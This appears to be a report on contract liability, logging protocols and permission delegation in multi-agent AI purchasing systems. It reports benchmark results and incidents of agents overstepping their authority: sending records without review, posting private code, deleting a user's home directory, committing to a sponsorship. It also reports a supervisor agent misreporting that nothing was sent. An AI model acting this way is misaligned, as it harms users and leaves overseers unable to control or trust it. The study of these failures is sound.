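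The parties also choose what happens after an unexpected outcome. The user may be free of it automatically, or may have to object and try to reach agreement with the other side. A third version requires prompt notice and also lets the user keep the deal. In the strictest version, a user that fails to give prompt notice remains bound. That version seems best suited to agent systems, because it limits how long a supplier can go on making goods that the buyer means to reject. But the draft doesn't specify when the notice period starts, which could be when the checker records its objection or only when a person reads it.

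The parties may also list the systems each side can use. Under one option, a party that uses an unlisted system answers for everything that system does, without the exception for unexpected outcomes. This might happen to a deployer whose orchestrator creates a subagent from an unlisted model during a negotiation.

### A chatbot, a trading program and a sponsorship

Courts have so far dealt mainly with simpler systems. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. The airline refused the claim and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

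A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia interpreted an airline's defence as a claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, so it did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that a customer need not check one part of a website against another. A supplier could make an argument similar to the customer's if one subagent told it that an order was fine while another had rejected the order.

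In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a contract that two programs had made. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. After a fault at Quoine cut off most of the usual orders, the exchange's software began closing some customers' positions at the best available price, which was B2C2's fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms said that completed orders were irreversible.

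Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. A program can't know anything in that sense, so the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. If he had expected that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and had set out to profit from this, B2C2 might have lost. They found that he had not, and held Quoine liable for breach of contract. Lord Mance dissented. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have realised on learning of such prices, and that any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

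The majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that it did exactly what its programmer had told it to do. The programmer had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin himself and could explain why. Nobody chose €24 in advance for the negotiator, so asking what its programmer thought about that price would not help. It might be better to ask what the person who wrote its prompt thought, but in an agent system the orchestrator may have written the prompt. Lord Mance's approach is easier to apply here because it depends on how the deal would look to a reasonable person. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would infer a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user deployed it, but left the matter to judges.

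*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a third incident, from a March 2026 *New York Times* report, in which an AI agent exceeded its instructions while its user slept. Sebastian Heyneman had asked the agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. By morning it had negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

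No court ruled on whether he owed the 24,000 francs. Article 7 would have attributed the agreement to him because he was using the agent. Under article 8, the result would have depended on whether the other side should have realised that he did not expect to become a sponsor. The threat to exclude him made the legal answer less important, but a small supplier would rarely have such leverage.

### What a company knows when only the checker saw the problem

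In the purchase, the checker had information that the deal broke the limit, and the negotiator had information that it had sent the acceptance. If no agent or person had put these two facts together, did the company know that it had accepted a deal above its limit?

With human staff, a court would start by imputing to the company whatever its employees knew that was relevant to their duties. The checker's job was to catch deals above the limit, so if it had been an employee, the company would have "known" of the problem before the acceptance went out, even though the checker had told nobody at the top.

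Some American courts have gone further and added together what different employees know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and another knew a different part, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge when they divide up work.

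This collective-knowledge doctrine remains disputed. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, a different federal appeals court rejected a similar jury instruction. It held that a jury may not assemble a guilty state of mind from facts that several employees each knew innocently. Some scholars also read the earlier case more narrowly, as finding the bank guilty because it chose to remain ignorant. The jury there had to find that the bank broke the rules wilfully, and the appeals court pointed to evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to them.

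The dispute hardly matters for the €12,000 debt, since a company can owe money under a contract whether or not it knew that its limit had failed. It would matter if the negotiator had also written, "Our compliance team has no objection." The negotiator might have had no reason to doubt this, and the checker never told the supplier anything. Combining what they knew would mean that the company had lied, although no agent had. Carelessness, the basis for liability in *Moffatt*, is more convincing. The company was careless if it let one part of its system vouch for another without connecting the two, and a claim for carelessness doesn't require anyone to have known the whole truth.

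Combining what different agents know could also produce a ratification, or later approval, that nobody gave. If the company knew what the checker knew, and the payment agent then paid the invoice, the company would seem to have approved the excess with full knowledge, even though nobody who worked there knew about it. A court should resist that conclusion, because ratification is supposed to be a choice by someone entitled to make it.

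The case for combining knowledge is still stronger for an agent system than for a bank with many branches, because the deployer decides which agents can write to each other and could have made the negotiator wait for the checker. But the agents' context windows contain thousands of pages that no agent identified as important. A reasonable compromise would treat the company as knowing about the warnings its agents raised, but not every fact they processed. Courts would then need the system's logs to establish when an agent raised a warning and where it went.

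### Who bears the loss

If the contract did not bind the company, the supplier might still sue it for the cost of wasted materials. The company might reply that the software had acted on its own. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was also at fault. Yao points out that the statute leaves open how to divide the loss between the user and the developer.

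Yao proposes to divide it by examining the interaction between the person and the AI system. The proposal classifies the particular step that caused harm, and a court would ask four questions about the log:

- Did a human set an overall objective?
- Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the system's stated scope and permissions?
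- Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example because it was irreversible or had legal consequences?

If the chain is intact but the step was unauthorized, the agent chose a bad way to pursue the user's goal. Yao compares the user in this case to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. If there is no chain, the agent has replaced the user's goal with its own. Yao compares this to a "frolic", in which an employee abandons the job for private purposes and the employer is no longer liable. The developer would then face strict liability for a defective product.

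Yao puts the Davos sponsorship in the first group. A general request to arrange meetings should not authorize a five-figure payment, so the developer or deployer may be liable for not providing a spending cap or a confirmation step. If the user had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make payments, he might share the blame.

The €12,000 acceptance belongs in the same group, since it served the company's aim of buying supplies but exceeded what the company had permitted. But the company was both user and deployer, so shifting the loss between those roles would not help it. The comparison with contractors is also of limited use to the supplier, because it concerns liability for a contractor's wrongs, such as careless damage, and people who hire contractors can still be bound by contracts they authorized the contractors to make. Yao's proposal would be more useful in a later dispute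 between the company and its software's developer. The proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would require an agent to describe any high-risk act and get confirmation before carrying it out, which would have stopped this purchase.

Banks have begun to say in their customer terms who bears the loss. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Citi did not allow outside AI agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions. Bank of America was limiting their access until it had worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes. Citi then changed its online agreement in November. A customer who gives an outside company's agent access to an account must now treat everything the agent does as the customer's own act, and Wells Fargo was due to make a similar change on 24 November, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가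 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

The customer is also responsible for what hackers do through the agent. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) adds that PNC and Citizens took similar steps in the same week, following JPMorgan and Bank of America, and that Citi's own AI agents are exempt. The same mistake can therefore cost a Citi customer more if the software came from another company.

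These terms resemble article 7 without the protection of article 8, since the customer is responsible even for acts that the bank had reason to think were unexpected. If the buying company's bank used such terms, the company could not expect the bank to reverse a €12,000 payment that the payment agent had sent. But the terms apply only between bank and customer, and don't determine whether the company owed the supplier anything. For consumers, the part about hacking looks easiest to challenge. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers can lose through unauthorized transfers, and a bank cannot make them waive that protection by contract. The bank would have to argue that a customer who handed over a login had authorized whatever followed.

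If AI systems were legal persons, the system itself could also be liable. In the abstract that Marginal Revolution reproduces, Rajagopalan argues that this would not help in the cases that most need it. She tests agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability against three kinds of deployment: one firm builds and runs the agent, the developer and deployer are separate but known, or neither can be identified. In the third kind, all five fail at some point because there is nobody to bear responsibility. Legal personhood would give a court a defendant, but one with no representative and no assets, and the court would have no way to stop the system.

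Her alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and driverless cars. It would require registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, records that trace the system over its whole life, and a way to suspend it. The supplier in the purchase can already identify the company that deployed the buying system, so it has little need for a new legal person to sue. If an anonymous operator had released the same system with a cryptocurrency wallet, the supplier could have received the same acceptance without being able to identify anyone to bill.

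## What do agent frameworks record about who agreed to what?

A court that asks what a company's agents had noticed, or whether a purchase followed from the user's goal, has to rely on the system's logs. Developers mainly choose how agents pass work to each other to get the work done, but the choice also affects what the logs record about who accepted, approved or declined a deal.

### Three ways to pass work

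OpenAI's developer kit for agents supports two designs and uses "handoff" only for the one that transfers the conversation itself. According to OpenAI, the new agent takes over and sees the entire history unless the developer adds a filter. The developer can also require the first agent to give a reason, which the system can log.

If the buying system worked this way, one transcript could contain the quote, the checker's objection and the acceptance, in order, but it would be harder to tell what each agent had agreed to. The receiving agent continues from the conversation so far, so a payment agent that takes over after "We accept" inherits those words whether or not it would have written them. If a filter removed the objection from what the payment agent received, a reader of the full transcript could wrongly think the agent had seen it. The log therefore has to keep both the whole conversation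 and what each agent received.

An agent can instead call another agent as a tool and get a result back. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends this when the main agent "should stay responsible for the final answer". That means the main agent writes the answer, but it doesn't settle who owes anything because of it. The main agent's log contains the request and the reply. If the checker replied "Over the limit, do not accept", anyone reading the log later could identify a refusal. A reply such as "Reliable supplier, fast delivery, price somewhat high" is much less clear, and the checker's reasoning is in its own log, if the developer kept one.

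Agents can also share a board or task list, as they do in Anthropic's experimental agent teams. When a teammate claims the task "get compliance clearance", the list records that it took the job on. A board that stores authors and times shows who posted an objection and when, but not who read it. If the checker posts an objection at 14:02 and the negotiator accepts the deal at 14:03, the negotiator may have ignored the objection or never fetched it. Similarly, silence after a proposed price could mean that the other agents agreed or that they never read the proposal. If teammates can write to each other directly, part of the negotiation may never appear on the board.

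### Messages that mean yes or no

Older agent systems tried to remove this ambiguity by labelling each message with the act it performed. The best-known labels came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in the 1990s. Liu (2026) counts 22 of them in *The Civilization Framework*. In a FIPA negotiation, the supplier would send a "propose" message with its price, and the buyer would answer with "accept-proposal" or "reject-proposal". An agent sends "refuse" when it declines to do something and "failure" when it tries but doesn't succeed.

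A reader can quickly answer many questions from a log of such messages. But FIPA defined the labels by what the sender believed and intended, which outsiders can't check. The log could show that the negotiator sent "accept-proposal", but not whether the negotiator met the standard's conditions for sending it. Singh developed his account of commitments to address this problem.

Today's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) mostly tracks work rather than agreement. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final in March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). One agent, the client, sends a task to another, the server. The client sees a description of the server and the task's number and current state, but not the server's memory, tools or plan.

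Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the states of a task. "Submitted" means the server has acknowledged the task, "working" means it is processing it, and "completed" means the task finished successfully. None of these three means that anyone accepted an offer. "Rejected" means the agent decided not to perform the task, at the start or later, and covers both an agent that can't proceed and one that won't. "Authentication required" concerns the caller's identity, not its permission to spend €12,000.

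These states can hide a refusal. Suppose the orchestrator uses A2A to ask the checker whether the deal meets the company's rules. If the checker answers no, its task is still marked "completed", so someone searching the log for rejected tasks would miss the refusal. Some software also merges the states. The health-AI company Corti offers two interfaces to its A2A agents, and according to its *Task lifecycle*, one of them reports "rejected" as "failed", with a description attached. Anyone who reads only the state would then mistake a refusal for a breakdown.

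The protocol also records little about who sent a message. Its sender field has only two meaningful values, one for the client's side and one for the server's, so "We accept" would look the same whether the negotiator, the orchestrator or an employee wrote it. Developers can add a name in an optional metadata field. Some exchanges leave no task record, because a server may answer a simple request with a single message, as Ghumare points out. An agreement made in that message would have no state to look up later.

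### What the signatures prove

Payment systems need stronger evidence. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Google has released a version that lets agents pay when no human is present, and has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. The alliance is using it as a starting point for specifications on purchases by agents (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

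AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* expresses permissions as mandates. The merchant checks one mandate for the purchase, and the payment companies check another for the payment. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits and identifies the key of the agent that may act within them. A closed mandate approves one checkout at one price. If the user is present, they approve the closed mandates directly. Otherwise, they approve open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs closed mandates that must comply with the open ones.

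The designers treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code must do all the checking. The screen where the user approves a mandate must not depend on a language model either. In the purchase, the company could sign an open mandate with a €10,000 cap. If the negotiator then signed for 500 units at €24, a total of €12,000, the party checking the cap would have to reject the mandate and return a receipt with the error. This protects the company only if the supplier insists on a mandate, because a supplier that starts production after an email never runs the check.

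The Legal Context Protocol covers the terms of a deal. The American Arbitration Association, which provides private dispute resolution, and a company called Integra Ledger launched it in June 2026. Software turns the exact text of the terms into a short code called a hash, and changing even a comma produces a different hash. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the parties attach the hash to the payment and each keep a copy of the terms. Either can later show which text applied without trusting the other's records.

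The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 3*, a pre-launch draft, adds a signature from the buyer for larger deals. It describes this signature as impossible to repudiate, which is too strong if a thief or a confused agent can use the key. The protocol's *Appendix E* is more careful and leaves the question of the signer's authority to the law.

| What someone signs | Who signs it | What it proves | What it leaves open |
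|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout (AP2) | Merchant | The goods and price on offer | Whether the buyer agreed |
| Open mandate (AP2) | User, or a trusted agent provider | The limits, and which agent key may act within them | Whether the user would want this purchase |
| Closed mandate with no human present (AP2) | Agent's key | That this key approved this checkout | Which subagent chose it, and whether another objected |
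| Receipt (AP2) | Merchant or payment processor | Whether it accepted the mandate | Whether the goods will arrive |
| Acceptance (Legal Context Protocol) | Buyer's key | That this key accepted these terms at this time | Whether the signer had authority |

AP2 doesn't yet cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another. If the company's mandate named the orchestrator's key, the negotiator could sign only by using that key, and the signature wouldn't show which agent had acted.

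The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A* describes a case much like the running example. A company lets its procurement agent sign deals below $10,000, and the agent tries to commit to $25,000 a year. The company's software sends the deal to a human, who approves it, and the agent then signs with its own key. The list of evidence that the parties hold afterwards includes the terms, the agent's signature, the seller's receipt and the buyer's policy on what the agent may sign, but not the human's approval. Unless the buyer stores the approval separately, the signature looks the same as one the agent produced without asking anyone. The policy also stays in the buyer's records, so a seller can't tell from the signature that the agent had a limit.

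### Promising for others

An agent can use its key to sign a statement about anything, including what other agents will do. Under promise theory, which the computer scientist Mark Burgess began developing in the 2000s to manage large computer networks, a statement about what other agents will do is not a promise. As Liu summarises it, the theory starts from the axiom that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. Promises are voluntary, an agent can't transfer them, and they differ from obligations.

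Suppose the orchestrator writes, "We will pay €12,000 on delivery." It has no money and doesn't make payments, so by this rule it is only predicting what the payment agent and the company will do. It could promise to tell the payment agent when the goods arrive, but a supplier would find that much less useful. Before it can responsibly say more, it has to collect statements from those whose conduct it describes:

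- from the payment agent, a promise to pay this supplier €12,000 on delivery;
- from the checker, a clearance for this price and quantity, and a promise to report any change in it;
- from the negotiator, a promise to send the acceptance only on the cleared terms;
- from the company, a signature, because the debt will be the company's.

All four have to concern the same deal, since a clearance at €20 a unit doesn't cover a price of €24. They also have to still be in force when the acceptance goes out. In the purchase, the checker had objected and the company hadn't signed, so the orchestrator had no basis for promising payment.

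The company can follow the rule without having a director approve every order. It can promise in advance to honour whatever its system accepts up to €10,000, because that is a promise about its own behaviour. An open mandate in AP2 is close to such a promise. Promise theory is more useful to a designer than to a court, though, because apparent authority can make a company pay for an order it never promised to honour.

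### A record of the €12,000 acceptance

A file of signatures and promises still leaves out the objections. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes a fuller record as part of a design for controlling agents while they run. SARC stands for state, action space, reward and constraints. A developer writes each legal or company rule as a constraint that software checks before, during or after an action, and the system logs the following for every action:

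α = ⟨P, planner, executor, tool, auth, C_eval⟩

P is the chain from the person or company that made the request through each agent that passed it on. The planner is the agent that chose the action and the executor is the one that carried it out with the tool. C_eval lists the constraints that the software actually checked, with the results. The authority, auth, is whatever every member of the chain was allowed to do:

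auth = authority(company) ∩ authority(orchestrator) ∩ authority(negotiator)

A limit on any one of them therefore applies to the action, at least in principle. Experiments are needed to show whether agents preserve such limits when they pass work on.

In the full design, a check before the email would have blocked the acceptance. Suppose the company had adopted only the records. Two of the entries might read:

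| | The review | The acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Company → orchestrator → checker | Company → orchestrator → negotiator |
| Planner | Orchestrator | Negotiator |
| Executor | Checker | Negotiator |
| Tool | Compare deal with company rules | Send email to supplier |
| Authority | Review orders | Negotiate up to €10,000, without signing |
| Constraints checked | Price limit: failed, €12,000 against €10,000 | None |

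A manager's weekly summary might reduce this to "the agent decided to buy". A reader couldn't tell from that which agent acted, that another had found the price too high, that the company had reserved the right to sign, or that no software checked the limit before the email left. "Buy" is also misleading, because the negotiator sent an email and nobody had paid anything. Besanson argues that such summaries hide the difference between a decision that someone delegated and one that an agent made by itself. He thinks the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight depends on that difference.

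Separating the planner from the executor also helps to locate the fault. The orchestrator had received the checker's objection. If it had chosen to accept and the negotiator had merely sent the acceptance, the system would have gone ahead even though the deciding agent had seen the objection. With the negotiator as planner, the more likely fault is that the objection never reached the negotiator.

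A reader can't confirm this from the six fields, however, because none of them records what an agent had read. SARC arranges its entries as a tree, with each subagent's actions under the call that started it. The tree shows who called whom, but not the order of events on different branches. A reader would also need timestamps to establish that the checker objected before the negotiator wrote, and a copy of the text in the negotiator's context window to establish that the negotiator didn't know about the objection.

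Some orders need approval from several people, such as the requester, a manager and the finance department. Besanson requires a developer to specify whether all of them must approve or any one is enough, and the default is all. The record should show each approval separately, because "approved" could otherwise mean only one of three people said yes.

Besanson tested the architecture on a simulated procurement task with 50 random variations. When the checks were exact, no purchase broke a hard limit. When he made the checks unreliable, violations returned roughly in line with the errors. This supports putting the limit in code instead of in a prompt, but a simulated buyer can't show how well investigators would reconstruct a real dispute from the records.

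### A person at the end of the chain

SARC puts the company at the start of each record. Liu goes further and makes the person the party that others deal with. His Civilization Framework groups one human, a permanent record of that human's tasks and commitments, and any number of replaceable agents into a unit he calls a civilization. In a company's civilization, the company takes the human's place as a legal person. The agents hold no official record of their own, and the person is always ultimately responsible for anything they do.

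Two such units reach an agreement when both of their records contain it; delivering a message isn't enough. Either side can make routine updates without waiting for the other, but a judgement that changes what the parties owe needs both signatures. If the company and the supplier had used this design, "We accept" would have entered the supplier's record as a message. The order would have remained unsettled until both had signed it, so the supplier would have had good reason to wait before starting production.

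Liu also limits how far an agent can speak for its person by how much of the record the agent can read. This is a sensible upper limit, since a negotiator that can't see the company's spending rules shouldn't be able to commit the company to €12,000. But being able to read the record isn't enough to give an agent authority, since the checker can read all the spending rules and nobody gave it the job of buying.

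Liu himself uses the part of the framework that coordinates one person's own agents every day, but the protocol between different people is still a design. He also ran 1,908 trials on one language model to test whether message order matters. The model adopted a false claim from another agent in 54.2% of trials when it couldn't check the claim and received it before answering. The figure was 31.6% when the claim arrived after the model had fixed its own answer, and 4.2% when the claim arrived first but the model could check it fully. Liu treats the results as exploratory because the experiment failed one of its planned controls, and the prompts for the two orders also differed in length. If the effect is real, an early "approved" could influence every agent that reads it, which is another reason for a log to record the order in which messages arrived.

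### What complete records cost

A complete record of the purchase would contain the company's spending limit, the supplier's prices and everything the agents wrote to each other. A supplier that could read it could set its next quote just under the limit, at €9,999. AP2 reduces this risk by having the agent show each party only the limits that party needs to check. If the cap is in the payment mandate, the payment companies can enforce it without telling the supplier. But a supplier that doesn't know about the cap can more easily claim that it relied on the negotiator's apparent authority, so the company must choose between keeping its limit secret and giving notice of it.

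Leaving content out of a record protects privacy but makes the record less useful. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, proposes signed receipts that record which tool an agent used, the decision on whether to allow it, and the time, but omit prompts and the content of requests. A receipt could prove that the system allowed the negotiator to send an email at 14:03, but someone would have to keep the email itself to prove that the negotiator accepted 500 units at €24.

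SARC keeps every agent's entries instead of merging them into the orchestrator's, so storage grows with each subagent. Besanson warns that after enough levels of delegation, even a complete log can leave the connection between an action and the person who requested it obscure. Buyers and suppliers also can't rely on each other's storage. In A2A, a server may return fewer messages from a task's history than the client asked for, so each side should keep its own copy of any records it may need as proof.

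Checks also take time. In one of Besanson's examples, a subagent three levels down inherits twelve constraints and has to check them all within its own time limit. If it can't, it must decline the work instead of skipping a check. Human approval takes much longer, so the draft Legal Context Protocol leaves purchases under a dollar unsigned. For the order of 500 units, waiting an afternoon for a director's signature would have been a minor inconvenience compared with a €12,000 dispute.

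## Does a permission survive being passed from agent to agent?

A company's instructions to its agent system may be rewritten several times before any agent acts on them. In the purchase, the negotiator would know about the €10,000 limit, and that the company had reserved the signature for itself, only if the orchestrator passed this on. Xu and colleagues hold that delegation may copy or narrow authority but may never widen it or make it take effect early. If the company has said it will sign after the compliance check, the agents must still wait for its signature once the check is complete.

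### A limit that can only shrink

Suppose the orchestrator wants to give the negotiator some room and restates the company's terms loosely:

| | Price limit | May the agent accept an offer? |
|---|---|---|
| Company to orchestrator | €10,000 | Only after the company signs |
| Orchestrator to negotiator | €15,000 | Yes, if the price is good |

As in Besanson's records, the negotiator's real authority is the intersection of the two grants:

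- price limit = min(€10,000, €15,000) = €10,000
- acceptance = the stricter of the two conditions = only after the company signs

If the orchestrator had written €8,000 instead, the negotiator could spend only €8,000. It couldn't get the other €2,000 back by asking the checker, but the orchestrator could restore it, because the company's grant to the orchestrator still covers that amount.

The intersection determines what the negotiator is entitled to do, but the words "up to €15,000" don't show that the real limit is lower. Xu and colleagues call it authorization drift when a restriction reaches the acting agent in a weaker form or not at all. Messages that treat an unmet condition as met also count as drift, such as "the company has signed" when it has only promised to.

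### Ninety thousand office tasks

Xu and colleagues built their benchmark, MasDrift, to measure how often agents overstep when nobody is attacking them. Each of its 600 tasks, like the vendor payments described earlier, requires some preparation and reserves further actions for the user. An average task has about four required steps and three reserved actions, and nearly all the reserved actions are irreversible.

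The researchers ran the tasks in nine arrangements. One was a single agent. Three were peer networks of two, four and eight agents, and three were supervisor trees with one, two and three levels, in which supervisors split up the work and workers at the bottom carry it out. The last two gave specialised roles to the agents in a four-peer network and a two-level tree. Five of the six model configurations used one model throughout, and the sixth put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of workers running the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. Including repeats with two defences, Xu and colleagues report 90,000 runs. (GPT-5.6 Sol alone probably had fewer than the others. All its rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 tasks, not 600.)

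The averages for the five single-model configurations, without a defence, were:

| Arrangement | Agents | Tasks with an unauthorized act | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Peer networks | 2 to 8 | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Tree, one level | 3 | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Tree, two levels | 7 | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Tree, three levels | 15 | 19.8% | 98.6% |
| All trees | 3 to 15 | 11.7% | 97.1% |

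Trees of agents completed more tasks but also broke more rules. Adding a third level barely increased the number of completed tasks, but it raised the rate of unauthorized acts by 8.1 points. Results also varied widely by model. In three-level trees, agents running Qwen3.7 Plus overstepped their permissions in 33.5% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is harder to say which feature of the trees caused this because, as Xu and colleagues point out, depth, the number of agents, handoffs and tool calls all rose together. The number of workers can't be the whole explanation, because a network of eight peers has as many workers as a three-level tree and overstepped in under 1% of tasks. Extra tool calls gave the deepest trees more chances to make a mistake, but they made only about seven times as many calls as the eight-peer networks, while unauthorized acts were about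 35 times as common. The prompts also differed. Only workers in trees had instructions to finish their part "end-to-end" and use all relevant tools, and that push to finish may explain some of the gap.

### Restrictions that agents lose and restrictions they ignore

In one run, a school asked a clinic for a child's immunization record. The user wanted the agents to prepare the record for a nurse to review before anything went to the school. The chief supervisor passed this on correctly to two team supervisors. One of them forwarded empty messages to its two workers, who worked out the goal for themselves and each sent the record to the school. The other team had received the restriction, so it stopped at the draft and asked the user. The chief supervisor then wrongly reported that nothing had been sent.

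When a restriction is lost, it is usually lost at the first handoff. A language model that read the handoffs placed 88% of the losses there, and 72% even in three-level trees. Adding levels therefore mostly adds agents that work from instructions that were already incomplete.

But lost restrictions explain only part of the results. In the three-level trees running Qwen3.7 Plus, agents overstepped in 33.5% of tasks, yet the judge found a lost or weakened restriction in only 1.3%. Most of those agents had apparently received the restriction and acted anyway. The judge missed about a sixth of the losses in a comparison with human labels, which is far too few to explain the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, lost the restriction in 44.7% of multi-agent runs but overstepped in only 0.6%. The data therefore show two separate failures, losing a restriction at a handoff and disregarding one that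 was received. Xu and colleagues emphasise the first, which is the only one that clearer handoffs would fix.

In trees, the mixed team, with GPT-5.6 Sol directing GPT-5.4 Nano workers, overstepped in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for Sol alone and 9.4% for Nano alone. Sol often left out the restriction when it restated the task, and the Nano workers lacked Sol's restraint. A company might well pair an expensive orchestrator with cheap subagents to save money. If it tested only the orchestrator, it would learn little about whether its negotiator will respect the €10,000 limit.

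Xu and colleagues also cite an incident from July 2026. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory, and a subagent running GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had never authorized. It isn't clear whether the subagent had lost the restriction to one directory or ignored it. Either way, it could delete the files only because it had much wider access than its task required.

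### Overstepping without a handoff

A single agent almost never overstepped in MasDrift, where the user states the restriction outright. But people are often less explicit. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one agent stays within what its user's instruction implies. It turns 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions fall outside the assignment. In one, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts sensitive code there from the user's account.

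The researchers ran every task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents could always complete the task without overstepping, but no access control stopped them if they tried. They overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's framework to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in the same framework.

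Overall, more reasoning barely changed the rate of unauthorized acts, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Agents also overstepped in runs where they finished the task, and 19.1% of completed runs included an unauthorized act. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in the material (17.6%). Models may have learned to recognise attacks better than they recognise the limits of an ordinary task.

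Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't ask. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, framework, effort and subject area, but they didn't control which agents asked, so the agents that did may already have been more cautious. The simulated user also always refused proposals that went too far, whereas a busy purchasing manager might approve some of them.

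These results can't be compared directly with MasDrift's, because the tasks and most of the models differ, but they suggest that removing handoffs would not be enough. If the company had written only "find us 500 units at a good price", a single buying agent with no orchestrator might also have accepted the offer.

### Two ways to keep the original limit

Xu and colleagues tried two defences. Both begin with a separate model that reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a rule for each tool. A rule states what the tool may act on and whether the agent may use it now, only after approval, or never. For the purchase, the rules might be:

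| Tool | What it may act on | When |
|---|---|---|
| Request a quote | Suppliers of these units | Now |
| Send an acceptance | Orders up to €10,000 | After the company approves |
| Change the purchasing rules | Nothing in this task | Never |

Before each tool call, the system checks what the call acts on and its timing against the rule, then applies the stricter of the two results. An acceptance at €12,000 is outside the rule, so the system denies it. An acceptance at €9,500 fits the rule but needs the company's approval first.

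The defences differ in where the rules come from when an agent makes a call. The first keeps the original rules outside the agent team and checks every call against them, whatever was said in the handoffs. The second passes the rules along with the task and applies the narrowing principle strictly. At each handoff, a model may tighten the rules for the next agent, but ordinary code prevents it from loosening them.

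The table gives the results for the eight multi-agent arrangements together. Changes in completion are in percentage points.

| Configuration | Unauthorized acts, no defence | With original rules | With passed-down rules | Completion, original rules | Completion, passed-down rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% | +0.7 | −6.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | −1.9 | −29.3 |
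| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | +1.1 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% | −4.1 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | −1.2 | −8.0 |
| Sol with Nano workers | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | −4.5 | −36.3 |

Passing the rules down stopped nearly all unauthorized acts, but it also stopped much of the permitted work. With Qwen3.7 Plus, it blocked 54.5% of the required tool calls that agents attempted. The model that tightened the rules was given the subtask but not the original request, and it couldn't predict everything a later agent would need. For example, an orchestrator might give a research subagent permission only to read catalogues. If that subagent then needs a quote, the system blocks its email to the supplier, even though the company had allowed such emails. No later handoff can loosen a rule, so each such mistake applies to every agent further down.

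Checking against the original rules avoids that problem, since a careless handoff can't change them. The check never blocked more than 3.5% of required calls. Most of the remaining unauthorized acts happened because the test had no real user and automatically approved every request for confirmation. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the results with every request refused, unauthorized acts fell to 0.1% or less, and GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate fell by another 5.8 points. A real company would approve some requests and refuse others, so its results should fall in between.

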